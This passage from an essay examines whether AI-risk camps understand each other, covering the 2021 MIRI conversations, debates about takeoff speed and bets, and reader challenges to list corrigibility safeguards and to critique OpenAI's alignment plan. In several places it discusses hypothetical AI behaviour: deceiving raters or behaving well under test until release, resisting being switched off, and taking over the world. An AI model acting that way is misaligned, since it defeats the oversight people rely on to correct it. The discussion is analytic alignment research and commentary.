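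The participants had very little immersion by Collins's standards. Thirty-five calls shared among eleven people on each side gave each person about three hours of moderated one-to-one conversation. Most of the other hours went into reading, forecasting and writing on the forum. Collins spent most of a decade among physicists before he passed his test. The project therefore provides little evidence about what immersion can do, although it does show that people can learn to state an opponent's main arguments in much less time.

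More time might have improved understanding without producing agreement. Collins, for instance, understood Barish's case about noise at LIGO well enough to find a gap in it, and the two still disagreed. So the small change in the forecasts is not evidence that the participants misunderstood each other, unless one already believes that anyone who understood the case for AI risk would accept it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, seems to support that belief. The experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. But people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it, so the same result would appear even if reading changed nobody's mind. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration are a partial counterexample, since they read a good deal and their median estimate hardly moved.

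All eleven skeptics had already spent months in the 2022 tournament and still put the risk below 1%, so anyone the tournament had persuaded was no longer eligible. The concerned participants were known to friends and colleagues as good advocates of their position. Choosing participants this way made for a well-informed discussion but left out the people most likely to change their minds.

The 2022 tournament had a different selection problem. One reader noted that 51% of its experts dropped out, compared with 19% of its superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who volunteered and stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Another noted that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in the effective altruism movement, so some of the gap between the two groups may have come from their communities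 rather than their knowledge.

A better experiment would recruit people with no firm opinion about AI risk and randomly assign them to spend several months talking with one camp or the other. Researchers could then compare how well each group predicted both camps' judgments on new cases, and separately record which side its members took. The existing projects began with people who had already chosen a side, so they cannot show whether understanding a camp tends to make someone join it.

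## The recorded conversations among alignment researchers in 2021

In September 2021, a year before the forecasting tournament ended, Yudkowsky began a series of typed conversations with people who were less pessimistic about alignment. MIRI set up the Discord channels and later published the transcripts. The transcripts record people's attempts to restate each other's views and the objections that followed, whereas surveys like the Forecasting Research Institute's record what people thought of the other side's arguments at the end of a project.

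The first conversations were between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who thought alignment might turn out to be manageable. They talked on 5, 8 and 14 September, for about ten hours in all, with Soares moderating. After each of the first two conversations, Ngo wrote a summary in a shared document, in paragraphs with labels such as "Eliezer, summarized by Richard". Yudkowsky commented on individual phrases, Ngo revised them, and Soares added his own notes. Christiano and several others joined later conversations. MIRI corrected typos, moved a few messages and removed some names, but cut nothing of substance.

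Ngo's summaries were restatement checks, and unusually strict ones, because Yudkowsky went through them word by word.

### Restating Yudkowsky

Ngo hoped that AI could do much of the work of alignment before it became dangerous. He thought a system trained to prove theorems or answer questions might understand the world better than people do without pursuing goals in it. Yudkowsky thought such a system was possible but that it was unlikely developers would build it first. His reason was what he calls consequentialism, meaning the search for actions that lead to a chosen outcome, not the moral theory. He argued that an AI that could solve very hard problems would have learned to search in a general way and could use the same ability to take over the world. He compared this to training an AI to drive red cars, which would also teach it to drive blue ones.

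Ngo first summarized Yudkowsky as saying that alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky said this amounted to lying down and dying, and that he meant they were not on course to be good enough. Ngo tried "will be very far from adequate", but Yudkowsky objected that "will" still sounded like an unconditional prediction. He accepted the sentence after Ngo added "on our current trajectory".

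Ngo's first version had the gist, and most readers would have accepted it. Soares thought "you can't" was a reasonable shorthand for Yudkowsky's view. But he also thought the distinction mattered, since a person who considers failure certain has no reason to keep working.

Yudkowsky made ten comments on Ngo's summary of the second conversation. Three complained that Ngo had presented something true by default as certain. Three others objected that Ngo had made an idea sound too important. For example, Ngo had called consequentialism "the core concept" that people had trouble grasping, and Yudkowsky wanted "a" instead of "the". He wrote that this habit seemed "to rhyme with a deeper failure of many EAs to pass the MIRI ITT" (EAs are effective altruists). He said he had talked about consequentialism at such length only because people kept getting stuck on it, and that with different opponents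 he would have talked about something else. He also suspected that people found it comfortable to picture MIRI as a group of eccentrics obsessed with one odd idea.

Ngo replied that his reasons were that consequentialism had kept coming up and that Yudkowsky had said his own understanding clicked with one thought experiment.

Anyone who learns a camp's views by debating it could make Ngo's mistake. Debates focus on the points the opponent doubts, so the opponent may mistake those points for the foundations of the camp's views. Collins could learn what physicists took for granted by listening to them talk to one another. Ngo knew Yudkowsky's writing well, but in these sessions he mainly heard replies to his own objections.

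Whether a paraphrase passed also depended on who judged it. In the second conversation, Soares worried there was a misunderstanding and asked Ngo to restate Yudkowsky's argument. Ngo wrote that an AI capable of such hard work "will need to" search broadly and flexibly, which would make the search hard to confine. Soares thought the restatement was good and concluded there had been no misunderstanding. Yudkowsky objected to "will need to", arguing that very little is necessary for every possible design.

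The transcripts don't show whether a blinded judge would have taken Ngo's paragraphs for the work of someone at MIRI. To test this, someone would have had to mix his uncorrected paragraphs with similar ones by Soares and show them, without names, to MIRI staff who had not followed the conversation.

### Predicting Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky twice asked Ngo to predict what he would say, which is a harder test than restating what he had said already.

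On the first occasion, Ngo and Yudkowsky were comparing an AI that proves theorems with one that solves scientific problems, and Yudkowsky asked Ngo why he, Yudkowsky, would consider science the more dangerous task. Ngo guessed that humans have to judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky said this was one factor. Ngo then guessed that science requires a lot of knowledge of the real world, which was close to Yudkowsky's second reason, that scientists have to make up hypotheses about the world. Yudkowsky supplied the third reason, which was that an AI designing an experiment has to plan by working out which actions will have which effects.

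Three days later, Ngo did worse at predicting Yudkowsky's answer. He observed that the part of the brain that recognises objects does not seem to pursue goals, and asked why a planning system couldn't also produce plans without being consequentialist. Yudkowsky asked Ngo what answer he expected. Ngo expected Yudkowsky to argue that if people train a system by rating its plans, it may learn to write plans that get good ratings instead of plans that are good.

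That is a standard worry about alignment. Yudkowsky restated it in his own terms and went on, "But suppose you manage to avoid that." He argued that even a system that did exactly what people asked would produce plans that steer events towards a particular outcome, because that is what a plan is. He compared a planner that wasn't consequentialist to "nonwet water". He thought the danger came from the work people wanted done, regardless of how the machine did it.

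Ngo answered a new question with one of the camp's standard arguments, as one would expect from somebody who had learned the arguments but not yet the intuition behind them. This is the best evidence in the transcripts that Ngo had not acquired the intuition, but it comes from only one question. It is also unclear whether a member of the camp would have done better, because nobody asked Soares to make the same prediction.

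### Homework exercises

Yudkowsky described the question about planning as a "look at the water" moment, after a story by the physicist Richard Feynman. Feynman met students who had learned that reflection from "a medium with an index" polarises light but didn't realise that this applied to sunlight reflected off water. Yudkowsky thought people who could define consequentialism failed to recognise it in new cases for the same reason. If he talked them out of one design, they came back with a more complicated one, like inventors of perpetual motion machines.

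Yudkowsky guessed that people could learn to see the pattern only by doing "homework exercises", and he said several times that he didn't know which ones to set. In the 2017 dialogue on security mindset, Coral had compared her listener to someone who nods along to a mathematician without becoming one. By 2021 Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of practice. He thought he had needed less practice than most people because he had a talent for this kind of mathematics. Even so, he had needed three examples before the general idea of optimisation became clear to him: human intelligence, evolution and a time-travel story he had written, in which events had to turn out so that the past stayed consistent.

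He did sketch a few exercises. One, from the third conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, was to take an agent whose choices supposedly broke the rules of expected utility, work out how to drain its money, and repeat this a few dozen times. Under expected utility theory, a consistent agent weights how much it wants each outcome by how likely that outcome is. In his notes, Soares gave the simple case of someone who trades five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges, losing an orange for nothing. Another exercise was to try to design an AI that lets people switch it off but doesn't manipulate them into doing so, and to see why each attempt fails. MIRI had once spent several days on this problem at a workshop.

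The first conversation also contains a small example of the skill. Ngo had suggested that an AI with a short attention span might be unable to carry out long plans. Yudkowsky said that someone with security mindset would see ways for this to go wrong. For instance, if earlier events had shaped anything the AI looked at, information about the past could get around the limit. A reader can understand this flaw once somebody points it out, but Yudkowsky claims that understanding it doesn't enable the reader to find the next one.

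The claim is plausible. Students in the security course that Schneier described learned by writing reviews of everyday things, and few people learn to prove theorems by reading proofs. Ngo was sympathetic to the claim and offered to switch from "skeptical-discussion-mode" to "learning-mode". He later pointed out that Yudkowsky, looking back on his long series of essays on rationality, had said his largest mistake was not realising that the hard part was practising the way of thinking. Ngo himself suggested correcting people's specific mistakes until they had seen enough cases to generalise. But nobody worked through a set of exercises in these conversations, so the conversations provide no evidence that exercises would succeed where explanation had failed.

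Ngo also wanted evidence that he could assess without first having the intuition. He argued that if expected utility was as deep a theory as Yudkowsky thought, it should have made some successful predictions that people didn't already expect. Yudkowsky replied that it mostly predicted things everybody knew, such as that people want some things more than others. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Ngo answered that people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and that predictions made in advance are about the only reliable protection against this.

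The two men were discussing separate questions. Practice might well be the only way to acquire an intuition, but that wouldn't make the intuition correct. People who practise astrology for years also come to see patterns that outsiders miss.

### What Yudkowsky would not explain

When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed, Ngo asked how they should proceed if Yudkowsky thought it would be wrong to explain directly what separates humans from chimpanzees. Part of the obstacle this time was that Yudkowsky thought publishing a true theory of how to build general intelligence would harm the world, and arguing from a false one would be unsound.

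Yudkowsky proposed a way around this. He had often learned some details about a subject and then realised that any details would have changed his mind in the same direction. His example was how some researchers had used the human brain to estimate the computing power a human-level AI would need. Human bodies and computers use energy in such different ways that nobody who knew the details would estimate one from the other. He thought that learning anything specific about general intelligence would likewise make the comparison with the brain less plausible, so people could come to doubt it more without hearing his theory. But he worried that only someone who had made real discoveries would find this convincing.

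Ngo said his own experience had been the opposite. He had once found the argument that AI would advance suddenly because humans had fairly convincing. He became less convinced after studying the details, since part of the human advance came from a sharp change in culture that would not be repeated when people trained AI. Soares understood Ngo to be asking Yudkowsky to withdraw the claim or clarify it. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to make the argument for exactly what Ngo cared about.

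An outsider cannot learn in conversation what an insider withholds. If Yudkowsky's secret theory matters to his intuitions, a skeptic may understand all the public sources and still not acquire those intuitions. The skeptic also cannot check whether the theory is any good.

In the same conversation Yudkowsky said that real science passes from mentor to student "in rare lineages and apprenticeships", and that this is why money alone could not produce it. Collins found something similar among the laser builders who failed until they had spent time with people who had succeeded. Those builders could tell whether they had learned enough by checking whether their laser worked, but someone learning to criticise plans for superintelligence has to rely mostly on the mentor's opinion.

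### Restating Ngo

Yudkowsky made fewer attempts to restate Ngo's views. In the first conversation, Ngo asked him for a summary, and he answered, "I'm not sure I could summarize your position in a non-straw way." In the third, while they were arguing about predictions, he spoke of people "feeling helpless" without a detailed theory. Ngo objected that he had "nowhere advocated for feeling helpless" and was only pointing out a warning sign. A few minutes later, Soares suggested that each paraphrase the other. Yudkowsky said he would find it hard because "epistemic helplessness is something I find painful to type out". They moved on without either paraphrase.

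Yudkowsky had repeated a description that Ngo had just rejected, which is one of the clearest ways to fail a restatement check. He did so again after publication, suggesting in the comments that Ngo had grown up believing that every powerful theory needed bold experimental successes. Ngo replied that he wanted predictions only to help him tell a precise idea from a suggestive metaphor.

In fairness to Yudkowsky, Ngo had given him less to restate. Ngo said he had mostly been trying to clarify Yudkowsky's ideas instead of making claims of his own. One outside reader, in Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, complained that this made it hard to see the thinking behind Ngo's questions. The same reader wondered "What even is the case here?" after reading a later document in which Ngo set out his case for optimism.

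Yudkowsky also admitted that he had come to the first conversation with prepared guesses about what the sticking point might be, which made some of his replies look evasive. He later called Ngo an "innocent bystander" to complaints mainly about other people. He often seems to have been answering an opponent he already had in mind.

Soares, who shared most of Yudkowsky's views, described Ngo's view better than Yudkowsky did. He suggested that Ngo's hopes depended on a period in which AI was useful but not yet dangerous, when researchers could learn how to align it and perhaps use it to make the world safe. Ngo gave this a thumbs-up.

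### Takeoff speed

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* argued that AI would change the economy dramatically before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Specifically, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, while world output now normally grows about 3%.

On 14 September Yudkowsky read the essay, typing his reactions as he went, and then argued about it with Christiano late into the night. Yudkowsky thought the essay misdescribed his side. It said that people who expect a fast takeoff think growth will jump from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He expected growth to stay at about 5% until everybody suddenly died. Christiano had described the opposing view in terms of economic growth, the measure he used himself, but Yudkowsky said that caring about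 growth felt "pretty alien" to him.

Yudkowsky also had trouble following Christiano. Christiano had written that people could probably already build an AI that would learn anything given enough time, but that it would be too slow to be worth building. Yudkowsky couldn't see what this had to do with the speed of takeoff, and wrote, "I cannot pass the ITT of the author."

During the conversation, Yudkowsky tried to restate Christiano's position by asking whether it mainly ruled out a world-ending AI with no forerunner that had contained 90% of its technology and earned a trillion dollars. Christiano said he had no strong view about the 90%. He claimed that earlier systems would have been able to do nearly the same thing, only less well. If an AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then years earlier there would have been one that could do it in a month. Yudkowsky had been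 comparing the systems by their technology, while Christiano meant their capabilities. This difference matters because Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is the chimpanzee, which has nearly all of a human's biological equipment but hardly any of a human's effect on the world.

Christiano did better at paraphrasing part of Yudkowsky's view. He said he now understood that Yudkowsky thought somebody might appear from nowhere with an AI that ended the world, but didn't expect anyone to do so with one that earned a fortune, because regulation and general sluggishness would keep the profits down. Yudkowsky accepted this paraphrase and added some technical reasons, such as that the dangerous AI might be the first to discover "the real core of generality". Christiano said he didn't believe any of those models and thought they were "bonkers".

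Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, also helped. In a later discussion with Christiano and Yudkowsky, she explained their dispute by comparing AI to the history of aviation. She said Yudkowsky saw general AI as the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk, which was still to come, and all earlier AI as the history of travel before it. Christiano, she said, thought the equivalent of the first flight had already happened, perhaps in 2012 with the image-recognition program AlexNet, and that AI was now going through the decades of investment that turned a flimsy prototype into commercial aviation. Cotra's role was like that of the physicists who spent time with astronomers and reported back. Her explanation was clearer than either man's, though only Christiano could say whether she had described his view correctly.

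### Turning intuitions into bets

Christiano argued that if Yudkowsky was going to say that events had surprised people like Christiano, he should say in advance what he expected to happen. Christiano repeated this argument in 2022.

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it very hard to agree on a bet. They considered the income from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Christiano expected it to rise smoothly, while Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if it stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano forecast that the chipmaker Nvidia would do worse than other companies exposed to AI, but Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky didn't "get to win until doom", because events would prove him right on the main question only shortly before the end of the world.

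Yudkowsky later told Christiano and Cotra that a deeper problem was that he and Christiano each saw their own view as the normal one that followed from current evidence, so each wanted to bet on existing trends. He imagined proposing a trend, hearing Christiano agree to bet on it, and protesting, "No that is MY trend".

In their first conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether his model ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said it ruled out very little. He thought a superhuman theorem-prover without goals of its own would plausibly be much easier to build than an AI for riskier work, though he didn't know how to build one without killing everybody. AI has since made that progress, as Ngo had expected, but Yudkowsky had not predicted otherwise.

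The two men eventually found one question on which their estimates differed. In November 2021 they estimated the chance that, by 2025, an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Yudkowsky therefore did better, but not by much. Suppose an observer had started with equal confidence in the two men's views and treated 8% and 16% as what those views implied. After the gold medal, the observer's confidence in Yudkowsky's view should be

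0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08) ≈ 0.67.

If no AI had managed it, confidence in Christiano's view would have risen to only 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.84), or about 52%. Both men had thought an AI success unlikely, as did the experts and superforecasters in the following year's tournament.

Even 67% is too high as a measure of who was right about takeoff, because Christiano may have misjudged how hard Olympiad problems are for a machine. The result also doesn't show whether progress came in a jump. A Google DeepMind system had reached silver-medal standard in 2024, just short of gold, which looks rather like the gradual improvement Christiano expected. Neither number bears on whether people could control a superintelligence.

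Ngo had more success when he asked Yudkowsky directly for the least impressive technology that he strongly expected not to exist before AI killed everyone. After some discussion, Yudkowsky named an AI that could make two strawberries identical down to their cells and put them on a plate. He thought this would require inventing a whole branch of engineering, and that the first AI able to do it would also be able to end the world. The prediction is useless as a bet because Yudkowsky could be proved right only after the disaster, but the question would work well in an ITT. Someone who understood where Yudkowsky thinks the danger begins should be able to name tasks just above and just below that threshold, and Yudkowsky could grade the answers.

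### After the conversations

At the end of the third conversation, Ngo said he had "a pretty reasonable broad outline" of Yudkowsky's views. He had not changed his mind much. He expected to move somewhat toward them after thinking about them longer, but probably not most of the way.

Ngo was more specific in the comments after publication. Soares had compared a plan powerful enough to save the world to a laser that has to stay on target despite fog and mirrors. In this analogy, people who try to switch off an AI or change its goals are more fog and mirrors, and a plan that corrects for other obstacles will tend to correct for them too. Yudkowsky had written "GOOD ANALOGY" beside this in Soares's notes. Ngo thought he could now come up with an analogy about as good. If so, he could explain the view in new ways as well as restate it, but he didn't offer an example for Yudkowsky to judge.

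Ngo still didn't know why Yudkowsky found the idea so much more compelling than he did. Yudkowsky might understand its details and implications better, or the two of them might differ in how much they trust abstract ideas. More conversation could in principle fix a difference in understanding, but it might not change how much either of them trusts abstract ideas. Soares had asked Ngo for a "before and after" account of how he understood Yudkowsky. That would have helped, but it would have been better for Ngo to predict Yudkowsky's answers to a fixed set of questions before the first conversation and to a similar set after the last.

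In the same comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth said that he relied heavily on the kind of reasoning Yudkowsky had been trying to convey, and apologised for not knowing a fast way to help others see it. He recommended taking courses in physics and economics, then looking for ways to apply their ideas that were different from those taught.

Wentworth also gave Ngo what he had been asking for, a prediction of utility theory that Wentworth had not seen anyone test. Bacteria can often turn one chemical into another and back again, using energy to do so. A bacterium should not do both at once, because it would burn energy only to end up where it started. Wentworth extended this to whole networks of reactions. He predicted that, at any moment, one should be able to assign every chemical a value such that the cell suppresses, or at least does not speed up, any reaction whose products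 are worth less than its inputs. Where this failed, biologists should find the cell doing something useful that they had overlooked. If they found nothing, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

Ngo called this a very useful example and thought collecting more was one of the most promising ways to help others understand Yudkowsky. Wentworth produced a new argument from the intuition, but he said he already had the intuition, so his success doesn't show that the conversations taught it to anyone.

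Wentworth added that he considered expected utility and consequentialism distinct, but wasn't sure whether Yudkowsky would agree. Ngo thought Yudkowsky saw the two as very closely related, and recalled him saying that he had adopted the word "consequentialism" mainly because people kept misunderstanding "expected utility maximisation".

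## Attempts to speak, write or criticise as the other camp would

Ngo restated Yudkowsky's views and tried to predict his answers, but always spoke as himself. Others have argued or written as members of a rival camp, or tried to produce a rival camp's criticisms before that camp published them.

### Rehearsing as Robin Hanson

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, debated Robin Hanson in July 2024. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* (2024), Shapira described his position as similar to Yudkowsky's. He put his estimate of the chance of doom at around 50% and Hanson's at less than 1%. To prepare, he read almost everything Hanson had written about AI doom, listened to interviews and rehearsed by arguing as Hanson. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* (2024), he admitted that the rehearsal "wasn't quite enough to fully anticipate the real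 Robin's answers".

Shapira finds Hanson harder to imitate than most of his guests. The others usually hold only a few beliefs about AI and have to work out their answers on the spot, so Shapira can work out the same answers himself. Hanson's answers rest on many connected claims, often supported by a study.

Shapira didn't list the answers he had failed to predict, but one exchange shows how an imitator could go wrong. He presented Hanson with a scheme from Hanson's 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that sorts the causes of progress into three levels. The first level contains the main processes that produce improvements, such as natural selection and human brains, the second contains things that make those processes work better, such as sex, writing and science, and the third contains particular inventions, such as the light bulb. Shapira put culture on the second level, but Hanson replied that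 he saw no reason not to put it on the first, alongside evolution. He argued that humans had had their brains for half a million years, so brains alone could not explain why progress sped up so recently. Someone who had learned Hanson's views from the 2008 debate might well have placed culture where Shapira did.

Other answers would have been easy to memorise. Hanson measures AI progress by the share of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people, and he thinks people may still be better at some jobs in 2100.

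Shapira spent five hours analysing the debate afterwards and continued to write arguments for Hanson. He imagined Hanson in 1970 explaining that people play chess well because they have a culture of books and shared games, then pointed out that the program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone. Hanson had not made this argument about chess, and he could accept it as an account of human players without concluding that a machine would need the same culture. Elsewhere Shapira was more careful and wrote that he assumed Hanson would give a certain reply. He could have tested whether he could predict Hanson's judgments by sending him a list of such replies to mark.

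Shapira's rehearsal is one of the more informative attempts because he compared it with the real Hanson and reported that it fell short. This suggests that someone can read widely and deliberately imitate a skeptic, yet still fail to predict the skeptic's answers. But "fully anticipate" is a high standard that even Hanson's colleagues might not meet.

### One author writing both sides

Zack M. Davis, who argued that passing an ITT is a niche skill, has written dialogues between a pessimist called Doomimir and an optimist called Simplicia. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (Davis, 2024) opens with Doomimir asking why he should tutor someone who didn't work everything out from "the empty string". The phrase is a joke about *AGI Ruin*, in which Yudkowsky wrote that he had figured out the difficulties with "the null string as input".

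Doomimir and Simplicia argue about whether training an AI to imitate good people could make it safe. Doomimir compares a language model to an actress who can play a drunk without being drunk. Simplicia answers with clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Researchers who looked inside small networks trained to predict the answers to such sums found that the networks actually compute them, by arranging the numbers in a circle. Doomimir says that arithmetic consists only of knowledge, whereas a model can know how a nice person would behave without being nice. Simplicia replies that an AI only needs to behave nicely, whatever it is like inside.

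Doomimir often sounds like the camp he represents. He says that a con man who pays back $5 may only be hoping to borrow more. *AGI Ruin* likewise argues that a clever enough AI can choose its behaviour to deceive the people watching it. When Simplicia finds a particular training failure unsurprising after the fact, Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted it.

In one place, though, Davis misses a reply that a pessimist would probably make. Doomimir has argued that people who rate an AI's answers will make mistakes, and that the AI will learn to exploit those mistakes. Simplicia responds that a network can learn to recognise handwritten digits even with twenty random labels for every correct one, provided that the correct label is still slightly more common than any single wrong one. Doomimir doesn't point out that this condition fails if the raters keep making the same mistake, for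 instance by preferring a flattering falsehood to the truth. Simplicia later asks him for empirical evidence, but Davis has a mail carrier ring the doorbell just as Doomimir begins to give it.

When one person writes both sides, neither character can object to being misrepresented. Davis may also understand one side better than the other. A blinded test like the one suggested for Ngo's paragraphs could show whether this is so, if each camp judged the character who speaks for it.

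LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests* page lists two shorter attempts. In February 2024 Alexandre Variengien posted a guess at the vision of Conjecture, an AI safety company. In November 2025 the user Dentosal tried to speak for effective altruists in *EA ITT: An attempt*. The page shows twelve comments on Variengien's post and none on Dentosal's, so unless effective altruists replied elsewhere, Dentosal did not learn whether they recognised their views in the post.

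### Writing the list from scratch

*AGI Ruin* set a different challenge, which was to write such a list without prompting. Nobody else had written one, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence about the whole field. He wrote that after 21 years "humanity still has only one gamepiece that can do that". He allowed that others might have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up comprehensibly, though he wasn't hopeful.

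Someone might also not publish a list because most of the points were already known, as Christiano thought, or because they wrote it only for themselves. In the discussion of Christiano's reply, another researcher said they had privately listed their own disagreements with *AGI Ruin* when it came out, and had found a lot of overlap with Christiano's. This was an accidental generation test for the empiricists' side, and it would have stayed unknown if Christiano had not published first.

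Yudkowsky also wrote that some of his analysis was bound to be wrong, and that finding and fixing the mistakes took the same ability as writing the list. By that standard, Christiano's 27 disagreements might show that he had the ability. But if Yudkowsky is the judge, he is likely to count them as evidence of ability only if he agrees with them. A generation test needs a judge who can recognise good criticism, and part of the dispute between the camps is about who can do that.

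### A list of safeguards

Readers asked Yudkowsky why he hadn't challenged other people to write the list. In June 2022 he tried something similar in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (Yudkowsky, 2022). Corrigibility is the tendency of an AI to let people correct it or switch it off, and a "tag" is an instalment of a story that several authors write in turns. In the one Yudkowsky was writing, a fictional civilisation lists the safeguards it would build into a limited AI, meant to do a single job without destroying the world. He gave himself an afternoon and invited readers to do better before he published his version a day or so later. Among his examples of suitable principles were "low impact" and "myopia" (caring only about the near future).

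He said he had little faith in tests like this one because he would fail many tests that other people built around things they found easy.

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit produced 15 principles in about 40 minutes. One was to penalise the AI if its state revealed much about distant parts of the world. If someone could work out the condition of an asteroid by inspecting the AI, the AI would probably have done something to the asteroid. Another was to surround the AI with small, fast systems that react to unusual behaviour. Someone replied that this was the best list so far.

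A different reader attacked Kulveit's third principle, that the AI should want to stop existing and should find that finishing its task was the simplest way to do so. The reader warned that a powerful AI with that goal might destroy everything so that nobody could ever rebuild it. Someone else defended the idea by comparing the AI to a good teacher, who is glad when the students no longer need one. The reader found a flaw in a proposal that was minutes or hours old, which is a small example of the skill Yudkowsky describes. But we don't know who the reader was, so we can't tell whether they were a pessimist or an outsider who had learned the skill.

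According to *Jan Kulveit's Corrigibility Thoughts Distilled*, Kulveit said he had written his list in Yudkowsky's way of thinking rather than his own. This was close to both an ITT and a generation test, because he produced new proposals from within a view he didn't normally take. He wasn't impressed by the exercise and thought a capable writer using GPT-3 could expand his list into a polished text within a few hours or days. He agreed that nobody could match Yudkowsky at writing fiction about alignment, but did not accept that only Yudkowsky could invent such principles.

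John Wentworth's list, which took him two or three hours, had fewer themes and developed them further. He wanted the AI to avoid affecting or even thinking about anything outside a small region of space and time, to plan in ways people could follow, and to stop with an informative error message at the first sign of trouble. He noticed that the principles conflict. An AI can't be sure of avoiding distant side effects, for instance, unless it thinks about distant things. He ended by saying that he didn't know what Yudkowsky meant by corrigibility, or whether the concept was coherent.

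Thomas Kwa compared these lists with Yudkowsky's in a comment on Udell (2022), *Dath Ilan's Views on Stopgap Corrigibility*, which reposted Yudkowsky's list. He wrote that, apart from a few omissions, no list looked clearly better than the others, and he thought most of the difference was a matter of taste. Christiano had predicted this when Yudkowsky set the challenge. Kwa also found Yudkowsky's safeguards less clearly fundamental than the points in *AGI Ruin*.

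If Kwa was right, Wentworth matched Yudkowsky without knowing what concept he was supposed to explain. That could mean he had the underlying skill and lacked only the word, which fits his 2021 remark that he relied on Yudkowsky's kind of reasoning. It could also mean that lists of safeguards are a poor measure of the skill. Kwa was a single judge, and he knew who had written what.

The omissions are hard to interpret as well. Yudkowsky's version, reproduced in *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, begins by requiring that the AI have no conscious experience. He says this rule is there for a moral reason, not for safety. Neither Kulveit nor Wentworth included it, but someone could be excellent at spotting dangers and still leave it out.

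### Criticising OpenAI's plan before MIRI did

In December 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares set readers a test closer to the two men's real work. OpenAI had published its plan for alignment, which was to train AI systems with human feedback, use AI to help people give that feedback, and eventually have AI do alignment research. Bensinger, in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (2022), reported that Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the plan but were glad OpenAI had published one. They were considering writing a critique and wanted readers to write their own first, ideally good enough to make MIRI's unnecessary. Soares said this was a chance for readers to show they would have seen the problems themselves. Yudkowsky asked them to say which points they had heard from someone at MIRI.

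One respondent spent about two hours on a list of 12 points. The list was numbered up to 13, with one number left blank because the respondent had deleted a point at random to show that no such list is complete. The respondent then sorted the points by origin. Three seemed original, three came from MIRI, and the respondent wasn't sure about the other six.

One of the original points was a question about who at OpenAI endorsed the plan, given that work on it would also speed up the development of more powerful AI. Another was a guess that only the alignment team did. The third was a summary of the plan as building an AI to make us smarter and then trying again. These points were not mainly about technical flaws. The points from MIRI were that OpenAI had no way to notice if its assumptions were wrong, that human feedback might solve only part of the problem, and that the plan left out what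 to do with an aligned AI.

The respondent guessed that, if MIRI had disappeared six years earlier, they might still have thought of two or three of the seven uncertain points. With the three original ones, that would make five or six of the 12. This guess may be unreliable, because people often cannot say where they first met an idea. The respondent had read most of MIRI's public work and attended some of its events, and described all their thinking on alignment as heavily inspired by it.

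Another respondent argued that testing an AI's behaviour can't show whether a sufficiently intelligent one is aligned, because an unaligned AI would behave well until people released it. Suppose that one such AI in 100 is aligned, and that they all behave perfectly in tests. The chance that an AI is aligned, given that it behaved well, is then

(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.01,

which is what it was before the test. An ITT has the same weakness if people who only copy a view pass it as often as people who understand it. Empiricists would dispute the premise, since they expect many unaligned systems to give themselves away.

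This respondent also thought that OpenAI's hope of using AI for alignment research was doomed, but couldn't explain why "in a way I think would convince anybody that doesn't already agree". Yudkowsky had said much the same about his own intuitions. The respondent may have picked up both the intuition and the difficulty of explaining it, or only the conclusion.

A third respondent was surprised that even a rough critique took about three hours, and a fourth dismissed the same part of the plan in one sentence, "This is not going to work." The fourth respondent's reasons included the models' weakness at mathematics and at long chains of reasoning. Those reasons now look weak, since language models have gone on to prove new theorems, but in 2022 they might well have convinced a judge that the writer was a pessimist. Writing criticisms that sound like a camp's is a different skill from writing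 correct ones.

These replies suggest that many people could criticise a plan in MIRI's style at short notice. They don't show that anyone had developed that ability independently of MIRI, because the participants had chosen to answer a MIRI challenge on a forum where they could read MIRI's arguments every week. Testing this would require giving the plan to capable people who had never read those arguments, such as computer security engineers.

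The challenge also had no judge or scoring rule, and Yudkowsky and Soares had not committed to writing a critique for comparison. They could have written one first and published a one-way hash of it, a code computed from the text that does not reveal it. Once they released the text, anyone could have used the hash to confirm that they had not changed it after reading the entries.

A comparison could also have helped estimate how many flaws both sides had missed. Suppose MIRI found 10 flaws and a reader found 12, including 6 of MIRI's 10. If the two worked independently and every flaw was equally easy to find, the reader found about 60% of all the flaws, so there are about 20 in total. Between them they found 10 + 12 − 6 = 16, so about 4 would remain. But a reader who had learned from MIRI would tend to miss the same flaws, so the true number remaining would be higher. Yudkowsky and Soares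 wanted more people who could spot a fatal flaw if MIRI overlooked it. Readers who think like MIRI would do well on the test but be less likely to catch such a flaw.

OpenAI's staff had a chance to say whether the critics understood them. A member of its alignment team thanked everyone and wrote a longer post on why he was optimistic, though he didn't expect it to persuade most of the forum. One commenter tried to state OpenAI's intuition after talking with researchers who worked on language models. The commenter thought OpenAI expected a model to predict text well enough to help with research long before it could work out that deceiving people would benefit it. This was a better attempt to speak for the other side than most of the critiques, because it explained why a sensible person might find the plan promising.

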